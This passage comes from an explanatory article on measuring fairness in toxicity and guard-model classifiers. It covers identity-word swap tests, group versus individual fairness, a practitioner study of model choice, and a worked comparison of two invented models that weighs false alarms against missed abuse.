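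OpenAI's largest gap was 13.2 points, between comments about heterosexual people and those about other sexual orientations. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of roughly 5 points, because comments mentioning homosexual people are more often toxic in this data. The remaining 8 points or so could reflect real unfairness, but measuring it would require error rates. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective fairer on this measure and Google's service less fair.

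*Lost in Moderation* measured both individual and group fairness on the same services, and in one case the results differed. Google's service wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, but replacing words for Muslims with words for a dominant group barely changed its average score. The researchers suggest that the false alarms came from related words such as "Islam", which the swap leaves in place. That would be a composition effect. Increases and decreases in score may also have canceled out, because the test averaged signed differences and Google's scores varied more than most.

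The two measures agreed for "gay". The word raised scores by an average of 0.24 compared with its dominant counterpart, and harmless comments about LGBTQIA+ people were among those the services flagged too often.

The services also missed far more toxic content when the abuse was mostly veiled, which leaves groups that mainly receive such abuse less protected. Perspective missed 21% of toxic Civil Comments but 75% of toxic statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of mostly veiled hate. Amazon's service missed 8% and 52%, respectively.

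Fasching and Lelkes removed such differences by putting 125 groups into the same sentences, which produced more than 1.3 million sentences in all. Scores depended heavily on the system. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 with Mistral's moderation service and 0.59 with Perspective. Differences between groups are harder to interpret because the list includes slurs and unprotected groups such as "anti-vaxxers", which should receive different hate speech scores. On positive sentences without slurs, average scores were below 0.02 for most systems but around 0.1 for Mistral's service and Perspective.

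Commercial services are also sensitive to rewording. In Achara and Chhabra's audit, paraphrasing the Civil Comments with GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the share that OpenAI's service flagged by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the identity category. For Clarifai's service, the change was 5 to 10 points. The paraphrases sometimes softened an insult, but in a manual check of 200 harmful comments, only 19 had become harmless.

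### Guard models

Nobody seems to have published a swap test of current guard models with a standard list of identity words, but some developers use swaps in training. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google had a language model find identity terms in the training texts and replace them with random terms from the same category. Human reviewers removed bad examples, and each new text kept the original's label. This swap augmentation gives asymmetric swaps the wrong label unless the reviewers remove them.

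Language models can also produce awkward swaps. One example pair in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) replaces "girl" with "masculine person". A guard model might react to the odd wording rather than the change of gender.

Hu compared four guard models with general models on about 1,400 texts, including harmless mentions of identity groups. The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more of the harmful content outside their documented coverage. The texts weren't matched across groups, so the comparison can't measure identity effects, but it shows why a swap test needs an accuracy figure beside it. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, flagged 85% of harmless texts and 92% of harmful ones. It would probably look consistent in a swap test, but its balanced accuracy was only about 54%.

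Guard models can also protect groups unequally because of what their policies cover. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that these models detect openly hateful and toxic text well but often miss stereotypes. Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranged from 0% to 90% across datasets. A group that people attack mainly through stereotypes would get less protection. A swap test wouldn't detect this gap if the model missed the same stereotypes about every group.

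Running the 2,947 matched HateCheck sentences through a guard model would be a quick, direct way to measure the identity effect. Researchers would first have to check that the guard's policy protects all seven groups. Otherwise they could mistake a gap in the policy, like the omission of immigrants from HateCheck's definition, for a fault in the model.

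## Choosing a model when the measures disagree

A site that has tested several classifiers still has to pick one, though a different one may score best on each measure. Ashktorab and colleagues studied how people choose by asking 24 machine learning practitioners at four US institutions to imagine launching a social media platform and decide which of three toxicity classifiers to deploy. These were the standard BERT model, the one trained with SenSeI for individual fairness and the one trained with TFCO for group fairness. The participants saw them only as Models A, B and C.

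They chose a model four times, each time after getting new information. First they saw overall accuracy figures, then the same figures for comments containing words for Black, LGBTQ and disabled people. Next they saw how each model classified four sentences when the identity words were changed, as in "a sad day for [lesbian, white, american] people everywhere". Finally they ran ten checks of their own.

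| Choice after seeing | Standard | Individually fair | Group-fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Accuracy by group | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Swapped sentences | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Their own checks | 38% | 46% | 17% |

### Why the practitioners changed their minds

At first, most participants wanted to catch as much abuse as possible, and the standard model had the highest toxic accuracy. After seeing the group figures, all ten who still preferred it said they wanted to catch as much abuse of minority groups as possible. The model's toxic accuracy of 94.2% on comments with words for Black people looked like excellent protection, but it also flagged two in five harmless comments with those words. One participant considered it the fairer model because it caught more abuse of minorities. The same screen showed the false alarm figures, and most of those who switched to the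 group-fair model cited them.

After seeing the swapped sentences, participants who chose the individually fair model liked that its verdicts stayed the same. Some of the others thought the sentences were slightly toxic and objected that this model labeled them all harmless. The screen didn't show the correct answers, so participants had to decide for themselves whether a consistent verdict was also right.

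The two fair models scored almost the same on both kinds of fairness. Yet after seeing the group figures, 12 people chose the group-fair model and 2 chose the individually fair one. After seeing the sentences, 1 chose the group-fair model and 16 chose the individually fair one. These choices probably reflect the particular groups and sentences they saw more than any general difference between the models.

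The study has other limits. Everyone saw the views in the same order, so the effect of each view can't be separated from the effect of the views before it. Ashktorab and colleagues intended the first three views as a tutorial and say they did not test how a view affects people's conclusions. With 24 participants, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the split between 50% and 42% shows no clear preference.

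The researchers' examples also influenced what participants tested when they explored freely. Of the 97 swap tests that participants customized, 54 reused a supplied sentence and changed only the identity words. When participants defined their own groups, 81% of the groups combined different identities from one category, such as "liberal" and "socialist", which can hide errors specific to one of them. The study is decent evidence that presentation affects which model people choose, but weak evidence about which model informed practitioners would prefer.

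### Are the two notions really rivals?

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two are not really in conflict. People usually associate individual fairness with consistency, the principle that like cases should be treated alike, and group fairness with egalitarianism, the principle that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. But consistency doesn't specify which cases are alike, and egalitarian views can help decide that.

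Binns gives the example of a college whose applicants from group A have lower test scores than those from group B. If the college concludes that adversity lowers group A's scores by an average of 100 points, it can require equal admission rates (a group measure) or treat a 1500 from group A as similar to a 1600 from group B (an individual measure). If it instead believes that the difference reflects free choices, it can require equal calibration or compare raw scores. Either belief can be expressed through either kind of measure. The measures conflict when someone combines an individual measure based on one belief with a group measure based on the other, which Binns calls a "blunt application" of fairness measures.

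*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) also treats individual and group fairness as connected. It measures overall unfairness with an inequality index and splits the total into unfairness within groups and between groups. The between-group part grows as the groups become smaller, until each contains one person.

For toxicity, the corresponding question is why raters so often label comments containing "gay" toxic. If people do attack gay people more, a good classifier should flag more of these comments, and equal accuracy and stable verdicts are both reasonable requirements. If raters judge harmless comments about gay people too harshly, equal flagging rates and swap tests are better guides than accuracy. So Binns's point that beliefs about the data matter more than whether a measure is individual or group-based carries over fairly well.

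One objection is that a single decision rule sometimes can't satisfy both requirements. Xu and Strohmer prove, for example, that the most accurate way to achieve statistical parity generally violates the Lipschitz condition. Binns answers this objection well by arguing that parity and raw similarity express different beliefs about the data, so a developer shouldn't demand both.

That reply works less well when a classifier misses veiled abuse and one group receives more of it. Binns seems right that the belief that everyone deserves equal protection from abuse can support both equal accuracy and stable verdicts. But a site that has to use an imperfect classifier may be able to equalize accuracy only by giving different verdicts to otherwise identical comments, so it still has to decide who bears the errors.

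Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, agrees that similarity has moral content and uses this to argue against individual fairness as a definition of fairness. Suppose one university uses a model that prefers white applicants because racism makes Black students less likely to succeed there, and another adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for disadvantage. Either system could satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a suitably chosen similarity measure. To say that only the first is unfair, we need a prior judgment about which uses of race are acceptable. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) likewise argues that individual fairness demands very little under some choices of features and distance.

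The same is true of swap tests, since someone has to decide which swaps to exempt. Fleisher also objects to training methods that require the result to stay the same whenever a protected characteristic changes, because they rule out deliberate corrections for disadvantage. Asking more people which cases are similar averages out random mistakes, but not a prejudice most people share. Group measures may reveal such a prejudice, which is one of Fleisher's reasons for using both kinds of measure.

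Another of Fleisher's arguments is about values that have no common scale. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science prizes. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still can't decide. If we treat indecision as equal distance from an ideal applicant, Claire must be as far from the ideal as Bridget both before and after the improvement. But the improvement must also bring Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can meet both conditions. Swap tests mostly avoid this problem because they only require us to judge whether two versions of a comment deserve the same verdict. The problem returns when a site has to weigh free expression against protection from abuse.

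### Weighing false alarms against missed abuse

Some participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study were unsure how to weigh the two kinds of error. Choosing by balanced accuracy doesn't avoid the question, because it implies a weight:

cost of one missed toxic comment / cost of one false alarm = non-toxic comments / toxic comments

In Civil Comments, 8% of comments are toxic, so non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by about 11.5 to 1. A developer who picks the model with the highest balanced accuracy therefore treats one missed toxic comment as equal to about 11.5 wrongly flagged ones.

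The ratio is far higher on ordinary social media. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets representing one day on Twitter in 2022. They found that 0.29% were hateful, or about 344 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one. In a sample of 100,000 tweets, a classifier with a toxic accuracy of 80% and a non-toxic accuracy of 95% would catch 232 of the 290 hateful tweets but also flag nearly 5,000 others. None of the classifiers they tested, including GPT-5.1, could catch most of the hateful tweets without many false alarms. But half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so the researchers recommend using classifiers to choose which tweets human moderators review.

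Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, asked social media users how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a fictional platform's decisions about 40 tweets. These are the average values on the scale the researchers preferred, which 68 people used:

| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweet | 18.15 | −28.08 |
| Harmless tweet | 36.32 | −16.69 |

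The wrong-decision column shows that users mind missed hate more than a wrongly moderated post, although Lammerts and colleagues write the opposite. Their conclusion holds if we also count the approval a correct decision would have earned, because a wrong decision then loses 53.01 points on a harmless tweet and 46.23 on a hateful one. Missed hate therefore weighs about 1.7 times as much as a wrongly moderated post if only errors count, and about 0.9 times as much if correct decisions count too.

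If a classifier's scores are calibrated, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This gives 0.37 with the first ratio and 0.53 with the second. A small survey about hate speech can't determine the right ratio for toxicity on a particular site, but it shows how much the result depends on what the site counts as a harm.

The two errors can also harm the same people. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) describes classifiers that miss subtle racism while flagging posts in which people recount experiencing it.

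### A procedure for choosing

A site could compare its candidate models as follows:

1. State the costs of false alarms and missed abuse before looking at the results. A range of ratios is better than a single number if people disagree or find the values hard to compare. Say what happens to flagged comments, since a delay costs less than a deletion.
2. Report toxic and non-toxic accuracy for each group, with 95% intervals. If an interval is too wide to support a conclusion, say so and collect more comments.
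3. Report the swap gap separately for toxic and non-toxic comments, leaving out exempt swaps. Add prediction consistency at the site's own threshold.
4. Split each group gap into its identity effect and its composition effect, swapping in both directions.
5. Match the remedy to the cause. Use swap training or rebalanced data if the identity word causes the gap. If the rest of the comment causes it, collect and label more of the comments the model gets wrong. If the labels are at fault, correct them before training anything.
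6. Repeat the measurements on new comments, and check whether simply moving the threshold would have done as well.

The direction in which identity words shift a model's scores matters as much as the size of the shift. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024), every model tested rated templates as more hateful when they mentioned gay people, Black people or Muslims, and as less hateful when they mentioned women or disabled people. Making such a model rely less on identity words should reduce both false alarms about the first three groups and missed abuse of the other two.

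Step 3 also needs care when both models are imperfect. Ben-David and colleagues show that reasonable measures of individual unfairness can differ sharply. Suppose a model flags 49 of the 50 versions of a harmless comment. By one measure, it mistreats 98% of the versions, but by another it is almost fair, because flagging the last version too would make it consistent. They also suggest a safer comparison, in which one model is preferable if every piece of evidence that it is unfair also counts against the other. This often leaves no winner, because each model has faults that the other lacks.

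### Two invented models

Suppose a site is choosing between two models and tests them on comments about Muslims and Christians. It has 1,000 toxic and 4,000 harmless comments about each group, so the margins of error for the differences between groups are below 4 percentage points.

| | Model 1: Muslims | Model 1: Christians | Model 2: Muslims | Model 2: Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic accuracy | 90% | 82% | 66% | 82% |
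| Non-toxic accuracy | 75% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 87.5% | 78.5% | 87% |

The gap in balanced accuracy is 5 points for Model 1 and 8.5 for Model 2, so Model 1 looks better on group fairness. Swap tests favor Model 2. The site swaps "Christian" into the comments about Muslims and splits each gap, subtracting the figure for Christians from the figure for Muslims:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
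|---|---|---|
| Swap gap, toxic comments | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Swap gap, non-toxic comments | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Toxic accuracy gap | +8 points | −16 points |
| Identity effect | +10 | +1 |
| Composition effect | −2 | −17 |
| Non-toxic accuracy gap | −18 points | −1 point |
| Identity effect | −16 | −1 |
| Composition effect | −2 | 0 |

Swapping "Muslim" into the comments about Christians gives similar results.

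If the site receives 10,000 comments a month about each group, 2,000 of them toxic, Model 1 makes 2,560 false alarms and misses 560 toxic comments. Model 2 makes 1,360 false alarms and misses 1,040. The costs are equal when

2,560 + 560r = 1,360 + 1,040r

where r is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. This gives r = 2.5. Model 1 is better if the site considers a miss more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and Model 2 is better otherwise. Balanced accuracy implies a ratio of 4 here and so favors Model 1, while both ratios from Lammerts and colleagues' survey favor Model 2.

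Model 1 needs training that makes it rely less on the word "Muslim". If this worked perfectly and changed nothing else, the model would treat comments about Muslims as it now treats the same comments with "Christian" in them. Its accuracy on non-toxic comments about Muslims would rise from 75% to 91%, and its accuracy on toxic ones would fall from 90% to 80%. Each month the site would wrongly flag 1,280 fewer comments about Muslims and miss 200 more toxic ones. This would be an improvement unless a miss is more than 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The balanced-accuracy gap would shrink to 2 points.

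Swap training would do almost nothing for Model 2, because its decisions barely depend on the identity word. The model misses the same abuse when the comments name Christians instead, perhaps because much of it is insinuation. The site should review the toxic comments about Muslims that the model missed, label more comments like them and retrain the model. If this raised toxic accuracy for Muslims to 78%, the site would catch 240 more toxic comments a month, and the balanced-accuracy gap would fall to 2.5 points.

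Reweighting the training data by group is riskier for Model 2. It might close the gap by making the model treat "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity, which would add false alarms about Muslims. Repeating the split would show this, because the composition effect would still be about −17 points and a new identity effect would offset it.

With these numbers, Model 1 is the better starting point despite its much larger swap gap. Once repaired, it would make 1,280 false alarms and miss 760 toxic comments, which is fewer errors of both kinds than Model 2 makes now. A repaired Model 2 would still do slightly worse, with 1,360 false alarms and 800 misses, and repairing it would require new labeled data.
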